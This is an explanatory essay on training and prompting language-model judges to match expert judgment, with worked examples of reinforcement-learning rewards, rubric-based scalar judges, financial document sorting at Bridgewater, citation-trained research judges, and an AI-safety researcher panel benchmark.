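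The labels in this method record which answer won, but the teacher model generates the reasons. A critique may reach the right verdict but give a reason unrelated to the labeller's choice. With condolence notes, for example, the teacher might correctly pick the chisel note but praise it for being short. The critiques therefore make the judge's verdicts easier to follow, but they aren't a record of what the experts noticed.

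### Rewarding correct verdicts

In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own reasoning, without needing a teacher's critiques, and is rewarded if its verdict matches the label. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters this way in *JudgeLRM*. The judge reasons about two answers and then scores each from 1 to 10. It earns 2 points if the scores put the answers in the right order and loses 1.5 if they don't. It can earn up to 1.2 more for scores that are close to the labelled ones and far enough apart, and 1 for using the right format.

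The judge produces several verdicts on the same pair, and the training method rates each against the others by its group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose, for simplicity, that a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that three out of four verdicts are right. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right verdict has an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.43 = 0.58, and the wrong one has −1.73. Training makes the reasoning behind the right verdicts more likely and the reasoning behind the wrong one less likely. If only one of the four is right, it gets 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so a right verdict has more weight when right verdicts are rare.

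If all four verdicts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. SFR-Judge's method has a similar gap, because 20 wrong evaluations don't include a good example. The Bradley–Terry loss pulls hardest on exactly these pairs. This could matter a lot for tacit quality, where the most valuable labels are the ones that contradict the model's existing taste. (A model that is merely unsure will get some verdicts right by luck, so the problem is limited to confident mistakes.)

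Chen and colleagues trained judges on labels from GPT-4 and tested them against both GPT-4's verdicts and people's. Their 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with people 78.3% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the same model trained to imitate GPT-4's evaluations. On new GPT-4 labels, the two were closer, at 83.7% and 82.0%.

The improvement from reinforcement learning over imitation also depended on the subject. F1, which combines precision and recall, was 4.5 points higher for questions about entertainment, where a model had rated 29% of the comparisons as needing reasoning. It was no higher for office software, where the model had rated 7% that way. There were only five subjects, but the pattern suggests that reinforcement learning helps most when a judge can work out the verdict step by step, which may not be possible when deciding which of two condolence notes is more moving.

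The starting model may matter too. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that training a generative judge from Llama-3.3-70B failed and that only a model already trained to reason worked, although Chen and colleagues succeeded with models that lacked such training.

### Fast judges that read a rubric

Scalar judges are fast because they don't generate text, but they usually don't take a rubric as input. *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, October 2026) describes a scalar judge that does use a rubric. A language model turns the output, together with its question and the criterion, into one embedding, and turns each rubric level's description into its own embedding. Each level's score is 100 times the cosine similarity between its embedding and the output's, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If a rubric has two levels with similarities of 0.62 and 0.60, their scores differ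 by 2 and their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

RubriX can store the embeddings of the levels and reuse them, so each judgement takes about 28 milliseconds however long the rubric is.

Its training combines two losses. The first is −log of the probability the judge gives the right level, which ignores how far off the other levels are. The second compares cumulative probabilities, so it is smaller for near misses. If the right level is 4 out of 5, this second loss is 0.25 for a judge that is certain of 3 and 0.75 for one that is certain of 1.

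Paramasivam and Rajkumar trained RubriX on 34,261 examples, taking at most 25 per criterion from the public datasets so that a few common criteria wouldn't dominate. They split the data by criterion so that they could test RubriX on criteria that weren't in its training data. On those criteria, RubriX chose the exact level 75.4% of the time, compared with 57.1% for Jev, a commercial judge that also generates no text, and 49.8% for the prompted base model without this training.

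However, about three quarters of those test cases came from a dataset that had also supplied two thirds of the training examples. Jev was more accurate than RubriX on six of eight sets of human labels from other sources. Splitting by criterion was therefore not enough to show how well RubriX would do on unfamiliar kinds of rubric. RubriX also brings the output and the level descriptions together only in the final comparison, so it can't check a particular fact in one against the other.

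### Testing the finished judge

A judge that scores each output separately gives the same scores in either order, so it has no order bias. Judges that read both outputs together need to be tested in both orders. JudgeLRM gave the same verdict after a swap 84.5% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the model it was trained from. Wang and colleagues also ran their comparison tests in both orders, but their main results give the better of the two runs for each judge. This inflates every judge's score, especially for judges with a strong order bias.

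The developer then compares the result with a human baseline on the same held-out pairs. Ideally, this baseline scores each labeller against the rest of the panel, as He and colleagues did.

### Options between prompting and training

Developers can also use labels without changing the model's weights, most simply by putting some labelled examples in the prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that with such examples GPT-4 gave the same verdict 77.5% of the time when the order of the two answers was swapped, up from 65.0%, but agreed with people about as often as before.

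*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) gave models one example for each possible score and found little improvement in most cases. It reports an exception for the fluency of summaries, where Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with people rose from 4.5% to 35.6%. The initial agreement was far below chance, which suggests that the model had been using the scale differently from people. A few examples can correct such a difference.

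In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), examples drawn from 20 labelled answers raised a judge's alignment with an annotator from 0.80 to 0.86, though the test had only 10 answers. Examples can show where a threshold lies or what a vague word means, but a few can't cover many exceptions.

Hand-rated works can also serve as references for a judge. *Training AI to Paint with Code* (Narreddi, 2026) describes training a model to write programs that paint watercolours. The first reward had nine parts, five of which measured nearly the same thing. Narreddi then rated 1,664 images as "love", "okay" or "nope" and built a pool of reference paintings from them. A judge model compared each new painting with two from the pool, and the share of comparisons the new painting won made up 60% of the new reward. Training reached the plateau from the first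 run three times faster and went past it, but the two scores aren't strictly comparable because the other parts of the reward had also changed.

This method uses the ratings to choose which works a new one must beat, but the judge model still picks the winner by its own standards. If the model tends to pick condolence notes in the "remarkable man" style, adding the chisel note to the pool won't help, because worse notes will beat it. Narreddi planned to train a reward model on the ratings next, which could have corrected this.

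Labels can also guide automatic revision of the prompt. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on conversations with shop chatbots that people had graded for bias, toxicity and personalisation. In one method, a model reads graded cases and writes twelve new rubrics, and the program keeps whichever rubric, old or new, best matches the human grades. On one set of conversations, a medium-sized version of this method cut a GPT judge's average error by 58% compared with the original prompt. When the mix of grades then changed abruptly, the revised rubric did 12% worse than the original until later revisions fixed it. Choosing examples automatically gave steadier results with a Gemma judge, cutting its error by 32% to 40% throughout, but helped the GPT judge much less.

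Revising a rubric seems to work largely by correcting how the judge uses the scale. *SPLICE* (2026) revised a rubric to match human ratings and found that the new version included four new strategies for calibrating scores, including an explicit instruction to score high by default. Revision can also add missing criteria, but a rubric can still only convey what can be put into words.

Reweighting keeps the attributes that can be put into words and learns how much each should count, much as Goldberg did with the psychologists. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, then fitted the weights that best predicted the labels. Average accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. This can work partly because judges often assess the attributes similarly but weight them differently. When two judges chose different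 winners, they still agreed 86% of the time on which answer had more of an attribute. Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 cases picked because models disagreed about them.

Reweighting can't add an attribute that isn't on the list, or make one attribute's effect depend on another. It is also slow, because comparing each pair on 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 calls. However, six well-chosen attributes gave most of the benefit.

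The method closest to training is soft prompt tuning, which adds learned vectors to the start of the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. The vectors work like extra words but don't correspond to any in the vocabulary. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained 32 of these vectors on 9,615 human-rated chatbot replies. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For toxicity, the smallest model's alpha rose from −0.75 to 0.74.

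Much of that gain probably came from learning to use the scale. Giving a larger model, Qwen 3.5 9B, the human labellers' full guidelines was enough to raise alpha for toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76. The learned vectors still did better than the guidelines for every model. With Qwen 3.5 9B, they worked just as well after Janusko and colleagues removed the written rubric, so the vectors conveyed the standard without any description of it. But with Llama 3.1 8B, removing the rubric lowered alpha for toxicity from 0.75 to 0.58.

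### How accuracy grows with the number of labels

Cao and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same held-out pairs. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for four judges that started between 64% and 71%. "256" means 256 labels from each of 17 datasets, and "all" means all 35,156 labels. The labels came from people, models and benchmarks.

| Method | Labels | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
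|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 256 | +1.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −2.1 |
| Reweighting | 256 | +4.0 | +4.1 | +1.7 | +3.3 |
| Prompt with six criteria chosen from the labels | all | +3.0 | +1.4 | +2.5 | +1.2 |
| Reweighting | all | +5.7 | +4.8 | +3.5 | +5.1 |
| Fine-tuning | all | +9.2 | +6.8 | +4.9 | +1.6 |

With few labels, reweighting improved the judges, but fine-tuning was no better on average than leaving them unchanged. With all the labels, fine-tuning was the best method for three of the four judges. In a separate test on three datasets, reweighting achieved most of its benefit by 128 to 256 labels. It learns only 87 weights, so it needs few examples and gains little from more.

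The results for fine-tuning suggest that further labels still contain information about exceptions and interactions, which a list of principles has no room for. *Auto-Rubric* (2025), which derived its criteria from 1.5% of a preference dataset, argues that the remaining labels mostly repeat the same principles, but this may be true only of principles that fit in a list.

Scalar judges also keep improving as many more labels are added. In *ResponseRank* (2025), a Bradley–Terry judge scored 33.2% on the test with a tenth of the training labels, 46.2% with half and 52.6% with all. The last fifth of the labels added only one point, so scores may have been close to levelling off for that model and dataset.

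A developer with fewer labels can start from a model that is already a trained judge. Wang and colleagues trained both SFR-Judge-8B, which was already a judge, and the ordinary Llama model of the same size on 12,500 pairs about summaries and answers based on documents. On a difficult test of judging such material, SFR-Judge-8B scored 55.6% and the Llama model scored 45.2%.

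## Sorting financial documents with expert instructions and with expert labels

The labels that Cao and colleagues used came from many sources. The hedge fund Bridgewater made a similar comparison using its own investors' judgments as the standard. Its AI group, AIA Labs, worked on it with Thinking Machines Lab, a startup that sells a model-training service called Tinker. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best general model reached 78.2% accuracy with expert-written instructions, while a smaller model trained on labelled documents reached 84.7%.

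### The six tasks

The aim was to sort the news, research and email that investors receive every day, so that they read only what matters. Three of the six tasks are about relevance. The model has to decide:

- whether a financial article is relevant to a senior investment professional
- whether a central bank document signals which way interest rates will move
- whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question.

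The other three tasks are about boilerplate, the standard text that recurs from one document to the next. In two, the model has to find where the boilerplate begins in a document or an email. In the third, it has to say whether a research document contains anything besides boilerplate, and find the last page of the new material.

Accuracy is the share of documents on which the model's answer matches the investors', averaged over the six tasks. When the model has to find where boilerplate begins, only an exact match counts.

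Su and colleagues illustrate the first task with two items from the *Financial Times*. Investors marked "Trump insists Greenland is his" as irrelevant and "US stocks close sharply lower after Trump threatens new China tariffs" as relevant, although both involve geopolitics and finance. Investors find such decisions easy but struggle to explain them.

This pair is not a very good example of tacit quality, though, because Su and colleagues explain the difference. They say that readers were unlikely to take the Greenland claim seriously in the context of the article. The second headline also reports a fall in share prices, so even a crude rule about market movements would separate the two.

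### What the instructions added

Su and colleagues first gave five general models a prompt that only stated each task, then had experts write fuller instructions. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Bare prompt | Expert instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.2 | 75.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2 | 77.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5 | 78.2 |

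Su and colleagues compare the first column to a coin flip, which slightly understates the models' performance, since a random guess at where the boilerplate begins would nearly always be wrong. But the models clearly lacked information, because a bare prompt doesn't specify what Bridgewater's investors care about or where they would cut off an email.

The experts also changed some of the tasks. An article about a small company's first sale of shares is obviously about finance, but it matters little to an investor who follows whole economies. So the experts replaced the choice between "relevant" and "irrelevant" with three labels: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. This made the models more accurate. Part of the experts' apparent taste was therefore a criterion that nobody had yet written down, much like those Shankar and colleagues saw practitioners add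 while grading.

The expert instructions raised GPT-5.5's score by 29.7 percentage points, and the trained model scored another 6.5 points higher. The instructions therefore closed most of the gap between GPT-5.5 with a bare prompt and the trained model.

Su and colleagues then tried to improve the prompts automatically and gained nothing. Automatic methods usually use labelled cases to revise the wording, so this result is probably their best evidence that the labels contain something that instructions can't convey. It isn't conclusive, because the revision method may have been weak. In *PromptOps*, for example, how much automatic revision helped depended heavily on the judge.

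The investors wanted at least 80% accuracy before they would trust a system in their daily work, and the best prompt reached 78.2%.

### Cleaning the labels

The first training labels came from outside vendors whose labellers weren't experts. Models trained on these labels performed poorly, and when Su and colleagues read the models' reasoning they realised that the labels were often wrong. It would have been expensive to have investors check them all, so they used a model to choose which ones to check:

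1. They trained a model on the non-expert labels.
2. They had this model label the same documents again.
3. Where its answer differed from the original label, they sent the document to experts.

Training teaches a model patterns that hold across many documents, and an isolated mistake doesn't fit the pattern. If a model can't reproduce a label that it was trained on, then either the label is wrong or the document is hard, and an expert should look at it in both cases. (This wouldn't work if the model trained for so long that it memorised every label.)

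The method can't find mistakes that the labellers made consistently. If they had marked every small share sale as relevant, the model would have learned to do the same, its answers would have matched the labels, and no expert would have seen those documents. The method is therefore good at removing careless mistakes, but much less good at removing those that come from a non-expert's idea of what matters. Any consistent mistakes would probably have lowered the trained model's score, because the test measured agreement with investors on held-out documents.

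A later project from the same lab suggests that a model can miss many errors when it checks labels. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL to Achieve State-of-the-Art on Text-to-SQL*, trained a model to turn questions into database queries. Before training, they had OpenAI's o3 and human experts look for errors in 2,500 examples from a public dataset. When o3 flagged an error, it was right 90.6% of the time, but it caught only 24.5% of the errors that the experts flagged.

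If 300 of 1,000 labels were wrong, a checker with o3's record would flag about 81 labels, of which 74 would actually be wrong. If experts looked only at those 81, then 226 of the remaining 919 labels, about a quarter, would still be wrong. The comparison is indirect, because o3 reviewed the examples without having been trained on them, and database queries fail in different ways from relevance labels. But it suggests experts should also check a random sample of the labels the model agrees with.

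Zhu and colleagues had people review every example. They trained Qwen3-235B, which Su and colleagues also used, on the original examples and on the corrected ones. The corrected examples improved its accuracy by 16%, 12% and 14% on three tests.

### Why ordinary training was not enough

Qwen3-235B is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and train it. Su and colleagues chose it because many researchers have studied its fine-tuning. It scored 44.8% before training. They began training it with a standard form of group-relative reinforcement learning, the method behind JudgeLRM.

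This raised accuracy by 28.7 points to 73.5%. The general models gained about as much from expert instructions, and all five scored above 73.5% with them. A team that stopped after cleaning its labels and running a standard training method would reasonably have concluded that prompting was better.

Three changes to the training took the model from 73.5% to 84.7%.

Su and colleagues compared three ways of ordering the training data: finishing one task before starting the next, mixing tasks within each batch (the group of examples a model learns from in one update), and rotating through the tasks one batch at a time. Rotation worked best, improving accuracy by 12.1% over mixed batches.

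**Limiting the influence of single tokens.** A model's weights may have changed between the time it writes an answer and the time it learns from it. The standard loss corrects for this by multiplying the effect of each token (a word or part of one) by a ratio:

ratio = token's probability now / token's probability when the model wrote it

If a token's probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.3, the ratio is 3, so the token counts three times as much. A few such tokens can dominate an update. Su and colleagues switched to a loss called CISPO, which puts asymmetric limits on the ratio (one is further from 1 than the other). With limits of 0.8 and 1.3, for example, the token would count only 1.3 times as much. CISPO worked best of the losses they tried, improving accuracy by 10.1% over the standard one.

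**Staying close to the best version so far.** In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model grades them token by token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a version that measures how far the student's probabilities depart from the teacher's. For one token, this can be estimated as:

penalty = log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

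A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.6 and the teacher 0.3 has a penalty of log 2, or 0.69. The teacher here was an earlier version of the student, though it is often a stronger model. Every 20 steps, the current student became the new teacher only if its accuracy on a validation set had reached a new high. The penalty let the student learn from the labels but discouraged it from drifting away from the best version so far. Updating the teacher worked 3.1% better than keeping the untrained model as the teacher throughout.

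Su and colleagues also tested the final recipe with one part removed at a time. Removing any one of the rotation, CISPO or distillation lowered accuracy below the best prompt's 78.2%. The separate gains add up to far more than the 11.2 points by which the final model beat the ordinary run, so the changes must depend on one another. The trained model's advantage over prompting therefore came from good labels combined with a recipe that took several rounds of experiments to find.

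Training doesn't always need this much adjustment. When Zhu and colleagues trained a newer model, Kimi-K2.6, on their corrected database examples, it scored 88.55% and beat the general models before they changed the reward. This may be because a program can check a database query by running it, which gives a clearer training signal than an investor's opinion about an article.

The final financial model made 15.3 mistakes per 100 documents, 29.8% fewer than the 21.8 made by GPT-5.5 with expert instructions. It also cost 13.8 times less per task to run. That figure excludes the cost of the labels, the experts' time and the training runs, which affects when a trained judge pays for itself. Su and colleagues attribute the saving to the model's smaller size, so any small model would be cheap to run, but training made this one accurate enough to use.

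### How much of this was taste

Su and colleagues argue that a prompt can convey only what an expert can put into words, and that fine-tuning avoids this limit. Their results fit that explanation, but half of the tasks are about boilerplate, which has little to do with taste.

Finding boilerplate is mostly a matter of convention. Bridgewater AIA Labs' own version of *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, for instance, ends with footnotes, a suggested citation and several paragraphs of legal notices. The boilerplate could reasonably begin at any of these, but only one choice can exactly match the expert's label. Labelled examples are a convenient way to teach such a convention, but an expert who noticed the ambiguity could also settle it in a sentence.

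The boilerplate tasks probably also account for much of the improvement. After the ordinary training run, the model's average F1 on the three relevance tasks was 88.95%. F1 differs from accuracy, but if accuracy on those tasks was also about 89%, the other three tasks must have averaged about 58% to give 73.5% overall. Perfect scores on the relevance tasks would then have raised the overall average by only 5.5 points, but the three changes raised it by 11.2. On this estimate, at least half of the late improvement came from finding boilerplate and new material.

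The first task, choosing articles that matter to an investor, is the most like judging a condolence note or a research idea. An average over six tasks can't show how much training helped with this one.

It's also unclear how much better any judge could do, because Su and colleagues don't report how often two investors agree. On a question with two possible answers, two investors who each match the consensus 92% of the time would agree with each other only 85% of the time. The trained model might therefore be about as reliable as a single investor, or much less reliable.

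### What the comparison leaves out

The test documents came from the same six tasks as the training documents. Su and colleagues say that AIA Labs has seen similar results on many other internal tasks, but those results also come from models trained for those tasks. These results don't show whether a model trained to sort articles for one kind of investor could sort them for another.

Bridgewater AIA Labs, in *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), warns that specialised training of this kind often risks overfitting, and that it can be unclear whether a model has generalised or memorised its examples. The lab calculated guaranteed minimum accuracies for a small model trained on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. These were within 6% to 11% of its training accuracy. But the guarantees hold only if new cases come from the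 same distribution as the training data, and financial news may not match that distribution for long.

On 20 January 2026, for example, the three main US share indexes had their worst day since 10 October after Trump threatened Europe with new tariffs in the dispute over Greenland, according to Reuters' *Wall Street posts biggest daily drop in three months*. The fall on 10 October was the one in the China tariffs story. The label on the Greenland article could still be right, because an article can be unimportant even if its subject later moves markets. But if a judge had learned from such labels to ignore Greenland, its owner would have needed new labels, while the owner of a prompted judge could have added a line to the prompt.

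The tasks also suit specialised training. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models reason with the philosophies of expert investors, reports that in earlier work on finance, specialised models consistently gained a lot on simpler tasks such as classification but didn't catch up with the best general models on complex reasoning. Sorting documents is close to the simple end, so the sorting results provide little evidence about whether a trained judge would be better at assessing an investment argument.

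Su and colleagues also report no test in which a general model received many labelled examples in its prompt. They compared large models given instructions with a smaller model trained on labels, so the model, the method and the information all changed at once. A few dozen labelled articles in the prompt might have conveyed some of the investors' standard to GPT-5.5 without any training, although long documents would soon have made such prompts expensive. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Thinking Machines earns money when customers train a model, so it had little reason to look for a better prompt.

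The general models in the comparison date from February to May 2026. Su and colleagues argue that newer models were improving slowly on these tasks, especially for their price. GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 and was only marginally more accurate. But GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 2.4 points after only seven weeks, and the trained model's lead was 6.5 points. By August, Zhu and colleagues were comparing their database model with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5. Their model was still more accurate, at 12% to 15% of the cost when it voted among 16 attempts. Nobody has published a comparison with these newer general models on the six financial tasks.

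## Judging research ideas by citations, expert panels and one researcher's choices

Bridgewater's investors all work for one firm and read the news for one purpose, so a label from one of them is a fair guide to what the others would say. Research ideas are harder to label, because nobody knows how good an idea is until somebody has tried it, and often not until years later. Developers have used three substitutes: how often other researchers cited the resulting paper, what a panel of experienced researchers thought of the proposal, and what one researcher would choose. Citations gave one project 720,341 labelled pairs and a panel gave another 92, while a third project asked each researcher for only 15 comparisons to learn from.

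### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a family of judges called Scientific Judge to predict which of two papers has more citations. From 2.1 million papers posted online by the end of 2024, they paired papers from the same field and about the same date where one had far more citations than the other. Without this matching, a judge could have done well just by picking older papers from bigger fields. The judges are given only each paper's title, abstract and date.

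Tong and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen3 in two sizes, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, using the group-relative reinforcement learning behind JudgeLRM. The judge reasons about the two papers and names a winner, receiving a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table shows percentage accuracy on 1,000 new pairs. GPT-5.4 Thinking was the best of the four large general models that they prompted without training.

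| Judge | Computer science | Mathematics | Physics | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 58.1 | 71.1 | 51.8 | 55.8 | 58.1 |
| Scientific Judge 4B | 78.6 | 82.8 | 74.1 | 75.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 73.4 | 79.9 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 69.7 |
| Scientific Judge 30B | 83.5 | 89.7 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87.5 | 84.8 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 81.6 |

The larger trained judge beat GPT-5.4 by 1.1 points, or 11 pairs out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 was four points ahead in computer science but behind in mathematics and physics. So training made a fairly small model about as accurate as a strong general one, but not clearly better. Each doubling of the training data added roughly the same number of points to accuracy.

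Part of the improvement over the untrained models comes from judging more consistently. Tong and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted a judge as right only if it picked the more-cited paper both times. Guessing independently each time would score 25%, but the smallest model they trained, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 5.3% before training. It was almost certainly choosing by position, or sometimes failing to answer, and much of its rise to 61.9% after training must come from no longer doing that.

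Part of the 4B model's gain probably also comes from reduced order bias. It picked the more-cited paper in both orders on 58.1% of pairs before training and 77.3% after. If it contradicted itself on two thirds of the remaining pairs before training and a third after, its accuracy when it saw each pair in only one order would have risen from 72% to 81%. The 19-point gain on the strict test would then be a 9-point gain in ordinary accuracy. Those fractions are guesses, because the strict score doesn't show how often the model contradicted itself. The comparison with GPT-5.4 should be less affected, since recent general models have little order bias.

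Tong and colleagues also tested the judges on labels of other kinds.

| Test | Pairs | 4B, before and after training | 30B, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 904 | 64.7 → 80.9 | 71.7 → 83.1 |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 65.3 → 79.4 | 76.8 → 88.5 |
| Altmetric scores, which measure attention online | 599 | 70.5 → 82.6 | 78.1 → 86.3 |

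They then trained separate judges on computer science papers alone. These judges improved in every other field, but the Qwen3 ones improved less than with the full training set. In physics, for example, the 30B judge gained 6.5 points instead of 16.8. The two largest judges built on the older Qwen2.5 models did about as well overall with computer science alone as with the full set. Some of this transfer presumably comes from consistency, because a model that stops choosing by position in one field will stop in the others.

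### What citation counts measure

The case for citations is that they record what many researchers did over several years, rather than one person's ten-minute judgement. The ICLR result supports this, because training a judge on citations made it better at predicting reviewers' scores, which are given before a paper has had much time to collect citations.

But a paper can collect citations because its topic is popular. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the judge correctly picks a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that optimisation will stay relevant for longer. That is a sensible way to predict attention, but it would favour a mediocre paper on optimisation as much as a good one.

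Tong and colleagues tested how much of the judge's skill came from knowing which topics and research groups are popular. They built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, and 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training improved accuracy on these pairs by 8.3 to 11.8 points, compared with 19.2 points for the 4B model and 13.0 for the 30B model on the main test. So the judge probably learned something about popularity, but it seems to have learned something else as well.

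Citations also come slowly to some papers that later become influential, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge. The papers from 2025 were so recent that their citation counts mostly measure early attention, so the first test in the table can't show whether the judge recognises papers whose influence comes later. Collecting more pairs wouldn't correct this systematic error.

Judging ideas that nobody has tried yet poses a further problem. Abstracts usually report results, and people cite a paper partly because its experiments worked. A proposal has no results, so a judge that learned to look for impressive ones would have less to go on. A small test in late 2025 suggests how much this could matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning by how quickly they gained citations, using only a summary of each paper's core idea, and all three did badly.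 When Gemini could read each paper's whole introduction and methods, its ranking correlated at 0.525 with the real one.

Tong and colleagues did apply their judge to untried ideas, using the 4B version as a reward model for a system that proposes follow-up research. The trained 30B system's ideas beat those it produced before training in 81.5% of comparisons, decided by majority vote among three general models. The figure was 73.0% when the untrained Qwen3-4B supplied the rewards, so most of the improvement didn't depend on citations. No researchers took part in this comparison, and nobody carried out the ideas.

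### A panel of AI safety researchers

Asking researchers to judge a proposal avoids the problems with citations, but researchers often disagree. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten experimental AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. They judged 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a security test had missed. Four researchers gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

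Baig and colleagues checked a label against the preferences of the two researchers who had judged the same proposals but hadn't taken part in that discussion. The table shows how often the labels and preferences agreed, in per cent.

| Confidence of the researcher who gave the label | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56 | 46 |
| Medium | 49 | 42 |
| Strong | 59 | 68 |
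| All | 53 | 49 |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, overall agreement with outsiders fell to 49%. Keeping only the confident labels raised agreement to 59% before discussion and 68% after it. Perhaps a researcher who is still confident after hearing a colleague's objections has usually read the proposal properly and has a reason that others would accept. But the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons and is the highest of six figures, so it may be partly luck.

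Recordings of the discussions suggest why agreement was so low. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. More time and better writing could fix most of these problems. But people can also disagree about a proposal they both understand perfectly. In 23% of the disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about, for instance, whether a technique would work on new cases, and in 21% they weighted importance, novelty and practicality differently.

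Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs where the labelling researcher's two scores differed by at least 2 points. For proposals that answered the same question, this raised agreement from 68% to 83% but cut the number of comparisons from 58 to 18. To get more comparisons, they also paired proposals that answered different questions, since all the scores are on the same scale. The same filter raised agreement on these pairs from 64% to 79%. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166.

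This left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals, with an estimated agreement of 77%. Often no single outsider had scored both proposals in a pair, so the estimate is based on comparing one outsider's score for each proposal to see which is higher. Where one outsider had scored both, agreement was 83%, but this covers only 50 pairs. Both figures are for the easiest cases, where one researcher was sure of the answer and thought the gap was large.

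### How prompted models did on the panel's pairs

Baig and colleagues tested 19 general models. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. They showed each model every pair in both orders and averaged its two answers into one verdict, so guessing scores 50%, compared with 25% on Tong and colleagues' test.

The uncertainty on each score is about ten points either way, so 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. It was also the best of many attempts, and if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, we would expect the luckiest to score about 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky, because its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning. When it scored proposals one at a time, more reasoning raised its score from 46% to 58%. No other model improved with more reasoning in both formats.

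In a separate experiment, changing the prompt changed the models' scores, though most of the changes were within the margin of error. Adding the rubric that the researchers had used raised Fable 5's score from 46% to 60%. Adding examples of the researchers' judgements to the rubric raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 48% to 54% but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. Kimi K3 reached 66% with both the rubric and the examples. When Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations, they found that the examples often led the models to use crude shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

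Fable 5 and other models dwelt on how well a proposal answered its question, although the rubric told them not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall accuracy was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. The researchers had put that instruction into words, so at least part of the gap between models and people comes from failing to follow a rubric, not from a lack of taste.

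Greater general ability doesn't seem to close the gap with people. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance here. The models' scores ranged from about 41% to 60%, and the test is so small that even the lowest score is within the margin of error of guessing.

Noise in the labels explains little of the gap, though the small sample leaves the size of the gap very uncertain. If a label and an outside researcher match the consensus equally often, then by the formulas for label noise, their 77% agreement means that each matches it about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score 87% against the labels, and Fable 5's score of 60% means that it matches the consensus on about 64% of pairs. The labels probably match the consensus more often than the outsiders do, because only the labels had to pass the confidence filter.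 If the labels match it 95% of the time, an outsider matches it 80% of the time and Fable 5 61%.

Another objection is that neither side had enough time. The researchers had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals alone and 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. That is very little for a project meant to take four months, and more time would presumably have prevented some of the misreadings. The models wrote at most a few thousand tokens per comparison and, unlike the researchers, could not talk to a colleague. So the benchmark shows that a model's quick opinion is worse than that of a researcher who has discussed the proposal, but not how the two would compare after a day's work.

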